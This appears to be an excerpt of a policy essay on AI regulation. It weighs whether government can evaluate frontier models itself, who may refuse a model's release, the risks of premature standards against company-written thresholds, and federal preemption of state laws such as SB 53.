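The proposals differ first on whether government can close the expertise gap. Thomas says that much of the knowledge needed is secret or tacit, and that government hiring and pay rules would keep away the people who have it. Khan thinks the government could acquire the access, methods and staff to evaluate models itself, although it would have to recruit from developers and guard against conflicts of interest. Britain's experience supports Khan on testing. But hiring from developers would not give the government a reliable measure of loss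 of control, because developers do not have one either.

The dispute over the power to refuse a release is partly about which mistake is worse. OpenAI's blueprint guards against an official blocking a safe model, while the FAA and FDA systems guard against a company releasing a dangerous one. A mistaken refusal can do serious harm, as it has to patients who waited for good drugs, but the government can reverse the refusal. That favours letting a public body refuse first, with a quick appeal and published grounds to limit abuse.

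They also differ on whether a premature standard does more harm than one that companies write for themselves. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 developers could foresee the dangers but not their exact form, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic has since rewritten its own thresholds repeatedly, which supports his view. But the companies' rules were also premature, because they rested on the same limited knowledge, and the companies had a commercial interest in the result.

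A regulator can have authority before the science is finished. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and trial design, and that cancer researchers helped shape the use of successive trial phases. Congress could likewise decide now who may refuse a model and leave the technical tests to rules that an agency can revise. Those rules would still take time to settle. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that, four years later, officials had not settled which incidents it covers.

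A premature federal law would do the most damage if it overrode state laws that already work. Khan warns that under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress could override SB 53 and similar laws before CAISI had the methods to replace them. Developers would then have fewer enforceable duties than they do today.
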